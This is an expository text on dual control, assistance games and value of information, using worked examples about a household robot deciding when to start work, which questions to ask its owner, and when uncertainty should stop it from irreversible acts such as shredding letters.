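Control engineers met the same problem around 1960. Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller acting on an uncertain process must both steer the process and probe it so that it can steer better later. He called this dual control. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, describes how, because such controllers are hard to compute, the field asked when probing has no benefit.

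The usual shortcut is certainty equivalence, in which the controller acts as if its current estimate of the unknown quantity were exact. It keeps updating the estimate, so it corresponds to the robot that keeps learning during its second phase but never chooses actions in order to learn. This shortcut is optimal for linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, in which the state changes linearly with the control, the sensors give a linear reading of the state, all noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, and the cost is quadratic.

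A thermostat shows why. Let θ be the number of degrees above or below the default that the owner would like, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each hour the robot sets the shift u, and the cost is (u − θ)². If its belief has mean m and variance P, the expected cost is

E[(u − θ)²] = (u − m)² + P.

Suppose the owner makes one remark an hour, equal to θ plus noise of variance 1, regardless of the setting. After t remarks P is 1/(1 + t), whatever the robot does. Setting u = m is therefore best every hour, and the robot gains nothing by planning to learn. It still benefits from listening throughout, because over 100 hours its total expected squared error is 5.2 if it keeps updating m and 11.1 if it stops after ten remarks.

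The general proof has to show that no control law can get extra information out of the data. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early treatments overlooked this point.

The argument fails once the action affects P. Suppose the owner now reacts only to changes, and her reaction is y = θu + e, where e is noise of variance 1. The further the robot moves the setting from the default, the more her reaction tells it, and at u = 0 it learns nothing. This is the model that Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use to isolate the effect. The variance after one reaction is

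P′ = P / (1 + P·u²).

A certainty-equivalent robot starts with m = 0, so it sets u = 0, hears only noise, and still has m = 0 an hour later. It therefore never moves, and its expected cost is 1 an hour, or 100 over 100 hours. A robot that sets u = 3 in the first hour has an expected cost of 10 for that hour and cuts the variance to 0.1. If it then follows its estimate, the other 99 hours add at most 9.9, for a total below 20. Over longer periods, the cost of never moving grows in proportion to T, while the cost with one well-chosen probe grows no faster than 2√T. The best policy usually has no closed form even in this small model, as Wang and colleagues note.

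Actions can also change how accurate the sensors are. In Corva's example, the noise in a sensor reading has variance 1 + x² at position x. If an agent's position has a predicted variance of 2, a reading reduces that variance to 2/3 if the agent stays at 0 and to 10/7 if it moves to 2. With fixed sensor noise, either choice would leave it equally certain.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse stated that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if past controls do not affect the uncertainty of the estimate. They also believed the converse, but Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a counterexample. Wang and colleagues explain that certainty equivalence can still be optimal when actions change the uncertainty, if this does not change the expected future cost, because there is then no reason to act just to gain information. Similarly, a reward learner has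 no reason to do so if no available evidence could change its plan.

Outside such cases, the loss can grow linearly with the horizon. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) identifies a range of problems in which the gap between a probing controller and a certainty-equivalent one grows this way.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives an example of such a loss when the reward is unknown. A caterpillar eats at a weed worth 21 a step. A nearby bush has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 150 a step and is otherwise worth nothing. Each move reduces the reward by 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. A certainty-equivalent agent values the weed at 420 and the bush at 280, so it stays at the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. If one bite reveals the bush's value, going to the bush, taking a bite and returning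 if it is worthless has a value of about 600.

A little probing often prevents most of this loss. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) models an online retailer that bids for advertising, and reports that certainty equivalence does well as long as the retailer's bids keep producing clicks to learn from. Learning stops when the plan sets the bid to zero, because a zero bid gives no information about clicks. A single positive bid is enough to restart it.

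## Why can an assistant start work before it knows what is wanted?

A probe is worthwhile only if the agent can get information now. Often it can't, because the person who has the answer is away. An assistant can use that time to do work that will be needed whatever the answer is, because its plan can include asking the question later.

### A pie for Alice

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a robot baking a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and she may want apple, blueberry or cherry. A guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three. In Shah's description on TalkRL, the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

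Suppose the three fillings are equally likely. The right pie is worth 1, a wrong pie is worth −1, and each step multiplies the value by 0.9. The crust takes two steps, asking and filling take one step each, and Alice is at home from step 3.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start early | crust | crust | ask | fill | | | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |
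| Ask first, then work | wait | wait | ask | crust | crust | fill | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |
| Guess | crust | crust | fill | | | | −⅓ × 0.9³ = −0.243 |
| Bake nothing | | | | | | | 0 |

The robot that starts early asks Alice the same question, at the same time, as the robot that asks first, and both get the same answer. The entire 0.125 difference comes from what they did in the two steps before she got home.

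Shah and colleagues modelled the kitchen as a POMDP and examined what an optimal policy does. Shah said on TalkRL that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is the behaviour people would want, and leaves aside how to get optimal agents in practice. The pie problem is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the last step. Each value in the table below is what the plan is worth at the start of that step.

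| Step | Pie so far | Belief (apple, blueberry, cherry) | Best action | Value | Value of baking on a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | start the crust | 0.656 | −0.243 |
| 2 | half a crust | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | finish the crust | 0.729 | −0.27 |
| 3 | crust | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ask Alice | 0.81 | −0.3 |
| 4 | crust | 1 for her answer, 0 for the others | put in that filling | 0.9 | no need to guess |

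The assistant's belief stays the same until Alice answers, but the value of the first two steps depends entirely on that belief changing later. Once the crust is ready, a planner that treats the belief as final can either fill the pie on a guess, for −0.3, or leave the crust alone, for 0. It leaves the crust alone, so it values a finished crust no more than an empty kitchen and won't start one if flour costs anything. The assistance equation for V(s, b) gives the same crust a value of 0.81, because the belief b′ on its right-hand side will assign probability 1 to the filling Alice names.

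The assistant's plan ends with "put in whatever she says", which makes it a conditional plan: its later actions depend on feedback that has not arrived. A policy in the acting phase of two-phase learning cannot include such a step, as Shah pointed out on TalkRL, because it maps the state of the kitchen to an action, and Alice's answer is not part of that state. A designer could tell a two-phase robot to make crusts while it waits, but then the designer has worked out the conditional plan and would have to do so again for the next task.

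The size of the loss depends on how much of the waiting time the robot could have filled. If the crust takes c steps and Alice is home from step h, the ask-first robot finishes later than the assistant by

min(c, h − 1)

steps. If Alice is at home all along, h is 1 and nothing is lost, because asking before the crust takes as long as asking after it. Here the delay is two steps, so the ask-first robot gets 81 per cent of the assistant's value. With a job of twenty steps and an absence at least as long, it would get 12 per cent.

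The robot can start without knowing when Alice will be back, because making the crust first is at least as good as asking first for every value of h. This plan relies on a human model in which she comes home and answers truthfully. If she never does, the robot has wasted only a crust.

### Where the plans branch

The crust can come first because a robot that knew the filling would also start with the crust, whichever filling it was. This gives a general test. Let V*_θ(s) be the value of state s to a robot that knows θ. No assistant can do better on average than

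U(s, b) = E_θ[V*_θ(s)],

with θ drawn from the belief b. If some action is optimal under every θ that b still allows, taking it leaves this ceiling where it was. The robot can go on taking such actions until it reaches a state where no single action is best under every remaining θ. That is where the plans branch, and it is the latest point at which the answer can arrive without forcing the robot to guess or wait.

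The highest possible value for the pie is 0.729, which comes from finishing at step 3 with the right filling. The assistant gets 0.073 less because it spends one step asking, and the ask-first robot gets 0.198 less. If Alice left a note on the counter, which takes no time to read, the assistant would reach 0.729.

The set of remaining values of θ can shrink as the robot works, and the shared part of the plan then grows. If the robot finds that the kitchen has neither apples nor blueberries, cherry pie is the only option left and the plan no longer branches. The robot therefore has a reason to wait until the branch to ask, even when asking earlier would take no more time, because it may learn in the meantime that it doesn't need to ask.

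The assistant may also start early because it is already fairly sure what is wanted. If it assigns probability q to the most likely filling, baking with that filling without asking is worth 0.729 × (2q − 1), which beats asking only if q is above 0.95. The threshold is lower if the answer takes longer to arrive. It is 0.77 if Alice isn't due until step 8.

However, the robot should start with work that is useful under every θ only if it will still be able to ask afterwards. Suppose Alice is at home in step 1 and then leaves for the week. A robot that knew the filling would still make the crust at once. But the assistant should ask first, finish at step 4 and get 0.656. If it starts with the crust, it will have nobody to ask when it reaches the branch, and the best it can then get is 0.

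This complication doesn't arise in the delayed-announcement game of Turner and colleagues, because the agent's actions don't affect when the announcement comes. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a passenger, who may drive to a place from which they can quickly reach many likely customers. Their result has two terms, the mean reward during the wait and the agent's position when the announcement comes. If every state has the same mean reward, only the position matters, and the agent should spend the whole wait preparing. If every state is an equally good starting point for the goals that may come, preparation is pointless and only the mean reward matters.

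The pie example is close to pure preparation. Until the robot adds a filling, nothing it does earns or loses reward, so only its state when the answer arrives matters. That state is worth 0.9 with the crust ready, 0.81 with half a crust, and 0.729 with none. Turner and colleagues also mention that an agent that goes too far away may become hard to reach and correct. This is like the week-long absence, except that the agent is away instead of the human.

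The robot may also benefit from starting work that is useful under only some values of θ, risking some materials to save time. Suppose a cherry pie needs a different crust. If the robot makes the ordinary crust right away, then two times in three it finishes at step 4, and one time in three it has to start again and finishes at step 6, no later than if it had waited. The average reward is 0.614, compared with 0.531 for waiting, so starting early is better unless wasting a crust reduces the reward by more than about 0.25.

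### Clues from what Alice is doing

The robot doesn't always have to wait for an answer, because people's actions reveal a lot about what they want. In another of Shah's examples on TalkRL, a robot in a kitchen starts with something clearly useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, Alice starts to collect the ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

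A learner that needs a separate demonstration can't help while it is still learning what is wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the robot gets complete demonstrations of the task, often with a person operating it by remote control, and acts in a later episode without the human. The robot does no work of its own during the demonstration. When Alice takes down the flour tonight, the robot can learn from that, but it can't use what it learned until tonight's pie is finished. As Shah put it, such a robot could watch her make an entire cake and help with the next one.

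Suppose Alice is equally likely to be making pie or soup. She collects two ingredients and then starts cooking. Each one is a pie ingredient with probability 0.8 if she is making pie and 0.2 if she is making soup. Having the bowl out when she starts cooking is worth 1 if she is making pie and −3 if she is making soup, because then it is in her way.

| What the robot has seen | Belief in pie | Value of fetching the bowl now |
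|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.5 | −1 |
| one pie ingredient | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| two pie ingredients | 0.94 | 0.76 |

After one pie ingredient, fetching the bowl is better than never fetching it. But if the robot can still fetch it in time after the next ingredient, it should wait. The chance that the next ingredient also points to pie is 0.68, in which case fetching the bowl is worth 0.76. Otherwise its belief in pie returns to 0.5 and it leaves the bowl in the cupboard. Waiting is worth 0.52. In the meantime, the robot can load the dishwasher, because Alice will want that done whatever she is cooking.

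Averaged over all evenings, the assistant gains 0.26 from the bowl. A robot that updates its belief but fetches the bowl as soon as doing so has positive value gains 0.1. A robot that spends the evening recording a demonstration gains nothing that evening. It may catch up later if Alice makes the same thing every time, and a full demonstration is probably the better way to learn lasting tastes, such as how she likes her kitchen arranged. But if she chooses a new dish each evening, last night's demonstration is little help in predicting tonight's.

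Newman (2024) makes a related argument about preferences that robots collect outside the task, by showing people abstract situations and asking which solution they would prefer. These data are a burden to collect, may not match what people prefer during the task, and miss preferences that change because of the collaboration. Newman proposes that robots instead learn from people's natural behaviour during the work, although behaviour is harder to interpret than a direct answer. For example, Alice may be taking down flour to thicken the soup rather than to bake.

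She may also know that the robot is watching and take out the cherries before the flour as a clue to what she wants. In the game that Lazarski and Fisac study, the robot updates its belief after each human action and before it replies, so it can use such a clue in the same round.

### A helper that guesses the goal as it goes

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household helper of this kind for simulated apartments. Watch-And-Help, an earlier challenge, gave the helper a recorded demonstration of the goal before it helped a person reach that goal. *NOPA* removes the demonstration, so the helper has to work out what the other agent is doing (setting the table, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal) while that agent does it. The helper isn't told how many objects the task involves, which ones, or where they should go.

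At each step the helper does the following.

1. It keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a predicted plan for reaching it. A neural network proposes the goals, and a planner works out how the person would pursue each one.
2. When the person acts, it throws out every guess whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. If none survive, or if the predictions have run out, it draws new ones.
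3. It lists the subgoals that appear in the surviving guesses, including intermediate ones on the way to the final goal. For each subgoal it computes p, the share of guesses that include it, and the number of steps it would save the person by doing it.
4. It picks the subgoal with the highest score, takes one step towards it, and starts again.

The score is p times the steps saved, minus penalties for the helper's own effort and for changing the home more than necessary. Like the crust of the pie, an intermediate subgoal is something the helper can work on before it knows the full goal. In one of the paper's illustrations, the person has picked up two forks. The helper infers that she wants two places set, but not whether they go on the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands her two plates instead of choosing a table.

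Some made-up numbers show how the score leads to this. Suppose handing over the plates saves her 3 steps and putting them on the right table saves her 5. She needs the plates in her hands under either goal, so handing them over has p = 1 and scores 3. With even odds on the table, placing them scores 2.5. Once the helper is more than 60 per cent sure of the table, it should put them there itself. (This leaves out the cost and the penalty.)

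A helper that starts early will sometimes be wrong, so its subgoals include returning objects that turn out not to be needed to where they came from. Puig and colleagues report that earlier helpers that acted on uncertain guesses could do harm, for instance by undoing parts of the task the person had already finished.

The helper is not a full assistant as the assistance equation defines one. Puig and colleagues state their problem as a form of POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state, but the planner scores each subgoal with the current value of p and does not account for what the person will reveal next. It would tend to fetch the bowl after the first ingredient. It still does the shared work early because it uses a simpler method, counting the steps saved on any subgoal that most of the guesses share. This works because the person is there to finish the job. In the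 pie example nobody else will add the filling, so the robot needs a plan that includes asking.

The helper also relies on separate learning episodes. Its goal-proposing network was trained on recordings of the other agent doing tasks alone in apartments set aside for training, with 6,000 recordings in the larger training set. The network uses only the starting state and the current state, because the helper's interventions would make the full history unlike those recordings. Learning from earlier episodes therefore supplies the prior, and learning within the task narrows it down to the current goal. Shah made a similar point about the kitchen robot on TalkRL, saying that it can learn and help within one episode if it already understands enough about how the world works and what θ is likely to be. A robot that didn't know which ingredients go into a pie would learn nothing about what Alice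 wants from seeing her take them out.

An assistant can also use what a person says as evidence of their goal. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), a person gives the assistant one or more instructions while working on a task, and the assistant combines these with the person's actions. In one problem, the two are setting a dinner table, and the assistant has to work out from context how many forks and knives to bring (three of each). In a simpler domain, the goal is one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can help by collecting keys or opening doors. The test set has 55 such problems, and the assistant starts each one without knowing the goal.

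More recent systems also learn the goal while they help. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer goals and tests it on the household challenge of Puig and colleagues. The helper revises its inference after each new observation and still uses their planner to choose the helping actions. *AssistanceZero* learns during the task on a far larger problem, helping to build in Minecraft.

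## When does an assistant ask, and which questions does it leave out?

Alice's robot needed one answer to finish the pie, but a robot in a real house is unsure about thousands of its owner's preferences, and each question takes some of the owner's time. An assistant needs no separate rule for choosing which questions to ask, because asking is one of its possible actions, and it compares all of them using V(s, b). Writing out that comparison for a single question shows which questions are worth asking and which can wait.

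### What an answer is worth

Let U(a, θ) be the total reward from carrying out plan a when the reward parameter is θ. Without another question, the best the robot can do is pick the plan with the highest average reward under its belief b. If it asks question q and hears the answer y, its belief becomes b_y and it can choose again. The value of information of q is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) · max_a E_{θ∼b_y}[U(a, θ)] − max_a E_{θ∼b}[U(a, θ)].

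The human model gives the probability of each answer. If asking lowers the reward by c, and the robot must ask now or never, it should ask when VoI(q) > c. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that must choose between asking the user a question and committing to an action. The paper traces the principle to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

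Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a short proof that an answer never has negative value in this calculation. The new beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the old belief. A robot that kept its old plan whatever the answer would therefore expect the same reward as before, and choosing the best plan after each answer can't lower that. As in the paperclips game, an answer that can't change the plan has no value. The proof assumes that asking doesn't remove any of the robot's options, and that people answer as the human model predicts. The tired owner who said yes or no at random violated the second assumption, and asking her left the assistant worse off.

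### Three questions in the study

Suppose the robot in the study gets a reward of 1 for doing what the owner prefers and 0 otherwise, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. It could ask her whether to file the papers, whether to shut the window when it rains, and whether to save the books or the photographs first if a pipe bursts. It is 70 per cent sure that she wants the papers filed and 95 per cent sure that she wants the window shut. It has no idea about the books and photographs, but the chance of a burst pipe is only 0.001.

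If the robot assigns probability p to the more likely answer, acting on that answer is worth p on average, and acting on a truthful reply is worth 1. The expected gain from asking is 1 − p, multiplied by the probability that the choice ever comes up.

| Question | Belief in the likelier answer | Chance that it matters | Gain | Gain minus cost | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the papers? | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
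| Shut the window? | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Books or photographs? | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | −0.0995 | 1 |

The robot should ask about the papers, shut the window without asking, and wait to ask about a burst pipe until a pipe bursts. A learner that picks questions for the information they give about θ would ask about the burst pipe first, because the answer provides a full bit.

The gain from asking is smaller if the answers are unreliable. If the owner's answer about the papers is right with probability r, and r is at least 0.7, the gain is r − 0.7. At r = 0.75 the gain is 0.05, so the robot shouldn't ask.

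Whether the robot should ask depends on the stake as well as on its belief. When a choice is certain to come up and the answer is truthful, the robot should ask until its confidence reaches 1 − c/stake, where c is the penalty for asking a question. If c is 0.05, that is 95 per cent for a stake of 1 and 99.5 per cent for a stake of 10. Dong and colleagues tested these stakes, with animals to guess for 1 point and diseases to diagnose for 10. In one of their examples, the agent kept questioning the patient for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. A threshold tuned for one kind of task will be wrong for another with a different stake.

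### Dinner, house paint and Martians

On TalkRL, Shah described a household robot that has just booted up and sets out to learn θ. It reasonably asks what time you like to have dinner, but later asks what colour you would paint your house, and then where you would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to the reward function, but a person wouldn't ask the last one because the situation will probably never come up. To know that, the robot has to predict what it will be doing later, and in a two-phase design that knowledge is in the part that plans and acts. Assistance offers what Shah called relevance-aware active learning, in which the robot can leave out the question about aliens and ask it later if it learns that they are about to land.

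A two-phase learner can estimate how likely a situation is and skip questions about unlikely ones, but it can't postpone a question, as the order for office supplies showed. Being unable to postpone hardly matters for the burst pipe alone. Asking when the pipe bursts gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the plan to ask then is worth only 0.0004 today.

This matters more when there are many such questions. Suppose the house holds 10,000 possible surprises like the burst pipe, each with probability 0.001, so about ten happen. A two-phase learner that asks about all of them loses 1,000 to gain 5. A two-phase learner that considers relevance asks about none and gains nothing. The assistant asks only about the ten that happen, for a net gain of 4.

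If the owner will be out of reach, as Alice was during her week away, the robot should ask in advance what to do about a burst pipe only if the stake is above 200, since 0.001 × 0.5 × 200 = 0.1. For the same reason, a babysitter asks about allergies before the parents leave, but not which film the children would like if the television broke.

If the owner will be reachable later, waiting can be better even for a question that passes the test VoI(q) > c. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that by noon she will file a few papers herself and so reveal what she wants, and the robot has other work until then. Asking at nine is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Waiting until noon and asking only if necessary is worth 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94. The robot therefore has to compare asking now with asking later as well as with acting now, and the formula for VoI(q) leaves out the comparison with asking later.

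How disruptive a question is also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites human-computer interaction research showing that the effect of an interruption on a person's work depends on its timing, and that people take time to recover from a badly timed one.

### Looking it up, or acting and being corrected

The robot may be able to find the answer without the owner. Suppose checking the labels on the piles carries a penalty of 0.04 and settles the question half the time. Checking first and asking only if necessary has an average penalty of 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 for asking straight away. In general, the robot should search before asking if the penalty for searching is less than the chance of success multiplied by the penalty for asking. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the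 robot should give up and ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this choice for agents that work on several tasks and share one person. Searching on one task leaves that person free to help with the others, but it takes time the agent could spend on work that doesn't depend on the answer.

The robot can also learn by acting, if the owner corrects its mistakes. Suppose the owner can replace a wrong choice about the papers with the right one, which reduces the reward by k. Acting at once is then worth 1 − 0.3k and asking is worth 0.9, so the robot should skip the question if k is below 1/3. For any belief p, the condition is (1 − p)k < c. Corrections work only for acts that someone can undo, which is one reason a robot might let a person stop it before it does something irreversible.

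Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, weights them, and simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a reply under each. The assistant then asks only if asking has the higher value. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. When they let the simulated user correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell. Every other method's total rose in this test, which used the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

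### Reward learners that ask only what matters

Information gain is the value of information for a robot rewarded for guessing θ well, whether or not it ever uses the guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that VoI(q) becomes the expected fall in entropy if the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true θ. A reward learner can avoid asking about the Martians by using a better reward to choose its questions, an idea researchers proposed long before the comparison with assistance.

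Chajewska et al. (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, alternated between analysing a decision and questioning the person it was for. At each step their algorithm asks the question with the highest value of information, and it stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a set limit. If answers are truthful and settle which option is best, a limit of 0.1 gives the same result as a question cost of 0.1. The two rules can differ when answers are unreliable. The robot in the study has an expected loss of 0.3 on the papers, so under the limit it would ask even if the answer were right only 75 per cent of the time. That answer would be worth 0.05, so under the question cost the robot would not ask.

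*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole series of questions as one planning problem. Boutilier observed that some aspects of what a person wants affect a decision much more than others. A system therefore has to balance the time and effort of questioning against the quality of the decision, and what it should ask next depends on what it may ask later. This makes the problem a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's preferences. Standard solution methods didn't work on it because its states and actions are continuous.

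Robotics research has mostly used the computationally simpler method of choosing questions one at a time to maximise information about the reward parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* why this wastes questions. Many parameter values give the same reward, and many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a learner can end up asking about differences that don't affect behaviour.

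They credit an earlier correction to Nils Wilde and two colleagues, who in 2020 chose questions by regret. Their method looks for two candidate rewards, A and B, that are both plausible and would each make the other's best plan look bad. It shows the person the two plans, ξ_A and ξ_B, and asks which is better. The score of a pair is

P(A) · P(B) · [R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A)].

Applying this separately to the study's three questions gives 0.42 for the papers, 0.095 for the window and 0.0005 for the burst pipe, which ranks them in the same order as the value of information. The drawback is that the learner must be able to work out the best plan for any candidate reward.

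Ellis and colleagues avoid that step. The designer supplies a measure f of how well two reward functions agree, for example whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same order. The learner asks the question that is expected to bring its remaining candidates into the closest agreement. Once they all agree under f, more questions would not help, even if the learner is still uncertain about the parameters. In simulated tests, this method beat information gain by up to 85 per cent at learning rewards that carry over to a new setting. In one test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon, and the result had to transfer to a different arm. The tests measured how well the learned reward matched the true one, not how well a robot performed with it.

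The behaviours used to compute f should represent the setting in which the robot will work. If none of them involve Martians, the learner gets no credit for asking about Martians. By choosing the behaviours, the designer predicts what the robot will encounter, a prediction Shah's assistant would make for itself. The learner can't revise that prediction if Martians do appear.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two scores for choosing the situations in which an expert should demonstrate. One is aimed at learning a reliable policy, the other at learning the reward itself. The second may favor demonstrations that give precise reward values in states the learner already knows to avoid. It is still the right score when the goal is to learn the reward, as when a biologist uses inverse reinforcement learning to understand how an animal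 behaves.

In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues using the model GPT-5.4-mini, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original, and its answers were about as accurate. In their household test, an assistant had to cook meals in a text simulation for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR asked all its questions before it committed to a plan, while the competing agents could also ask while they worked. For people it had no examples of, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences, against 44 per cent for a model that others had trained for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Choosing the right questions apparently helped more in this test than being able to ask later, though the result might differ in a household where more unexpected things happen.

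### What looking one question ahead misses

VoI(q) is calculated as if the robot acts as soon as it hears the answer, so a useful question can have a value of 0. Suppose that a document belongs in one of four drawers, all equally likely. Filing it in the right drawer gives a reward of 1, a wrong drawer gives −1, and leaving it on the desk gives 0. The robot can ask whether the drawer is on the left or the right, and whether it is at the top or the bottom. Each question reduces the reward by 0.1. After one answer, two drawers remain, and filing has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as leaving the document on the desk. Each question alone therefore has a value of 0, and a robot that looks only one question ahead asks neither. Asking both would raise the reward from 0 to 1, less 0.2 for the questions, so the robot misses a net gain of 0.8. A learner that maximises information would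 do better here, because each answer gives it one bit of information.

Guessing games show the same problem. In the animal game of Dong and colleagues there are 100 candidates, and a right guess is worth 1. If all of them are equally likely, a guess is worth 0.01 on average, or 0.02 after any yes-or-no question, whether the question splits the animals in half or asks about a single one. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an exact one-step rule would guess immediately. But seven questions that each halve the list always find the animal, for a net reward of at least 0.65. The problem does not show up in the medical game, because with 15 equally likely diseases and a stake of 10, a single question raises the expected reward by 0.67.

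When answers have diminishing returns, an earlier answer never makes a later question more valuable. Ellis and colleagues point out that choosing the best question at each step then achieves, on average, at least 63 per cent of the improvement from the best full plan. The condition fails in the four-drawer example, where the first answer is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. According to Ellis and colleagues, the usual scores for choosing questions don't satisfy it either. They still choose one question at a time, because planning a whole series of questions with uncertain answers is intractable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also choose one question at a time, and call their one-step estimate myopic.

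A simple remedy is to ask a question with more possible answers. "Which of the four drawers?" has a value of 1 even for a robot that looks only one question ahead. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, so whether the agent finds such a question depends on the options it is given.

Their results also show the opposite error. With Gemini-2.5-Flash on the two guessing games, the agent scored 5.01 at a question cost of 0.05, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. At a cost of 0.2 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An exact one-step rule can't do worse on average than acting at once, because it asks only when the next answer is expected to be worth its cost. The agent must have overestimated what the answers were worth, probably because the model's stated probabilities were off.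 Dong and colleagues found those probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the stakes were ten times as high for diseases.

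## Does uncertainty about the reward keep an agent from irreversible acts?

A robot that misjudges the value of an answer usually wastes no more than one question, but it can lose far more by doing something it can't undo. Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to prevent such acts, because the robot holds back only if it also expects to learn more.

Suppose a robot can shred a box of old letters that sits on a shelf. The owner may want the shelf space, in which case shredding is worth +10, or she may want the letters, in which case it is worth −8. The robot assigns each case a probability of 0.5. Leaving the box alone is worth 0, and each step of delay multiplies the value of any later reward by 0.9.

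| What the robot expects | Shred now | Wait one step, then choose | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn nothing more | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | shred now |
| To learn at the next step what she wants | 1 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 | wait |

The robot is equally uncertain in both rows. If the stakes were raised to +1,000 and −998, the robot in the first row would still shred the letters, because shredding would still be worth 1 on average. In the second row, waiting would then be worth 450.

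The first row applies to a two-phase learner whenever it acts, even if the owner will be home in an hour, because it plans with the mean reward. The second row applies to an assistant if its human model predicts an answer, even with a small probability. If the answer arrives at the next step with probability q, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4q), which is more than 1 once q is above 2.8 per cent. If the answer is certain but slow, the robot should wait up to 15 steps for it.

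The act must also be hard to reverse. If the robot could easily fetch the box back from the cellar, it should put it there at once and let the owner correct it, as with the papers. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the same three conditions for delay to be worthwhile: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The chapter's example is climate policy, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. If a leaking pipe is about to ruin the study, and the robot can reach it only by destroying the box, the damage from waiting a step may outweigh the benefit of the answer. In the example above, the robot should act at once if the delay does more than 3.5 points of damage.

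### Option value in economics

Economists worked out this calculation for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year, found an extra value in preserving a place while its worth is still uncertain. Economists call this the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each period, development is permanent, and the owner learns the future benefits at the start of the second period. If D is the future value of the land when developed and N its future value when preserved, the quasi-option value is

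E[max(N, D)] − max(E[N], E[D]).

This is VoI(q) for a question that reveals the future benefits, so it can't be negative. For the letters, N is worth 0 and D is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability. The expected value is 5 if the agent learns the benefits before choosing and 1 if it doesn't, so the difference is 4, or 3.6 after a step of discounting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treat an investment as an option that a firm can exercise or keep, use a slightly different measure. They take the value of the best plan when waiting is possible and subtract the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never, which gives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 for the letters. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how they differ. The 3.6 is what learning adds for a robot that will wait anyway, while the 3.5 is the most a robot should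 give up for the chance to wait.

Traeger's rule is to act now only if the gain from acting now rather than never exceeds the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is what the chance to act later is worth without any new information. Suppose the answer about the letters arrives with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth 1.62, of which 0.9 is the simple option value and 0.72 the quasi-option value. A planner who compared the gain of 1 with the quasi-option value alone would shred the letters, even though waiting is worth more.

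This matters more in some cases than in others. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and others of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

### The off switch

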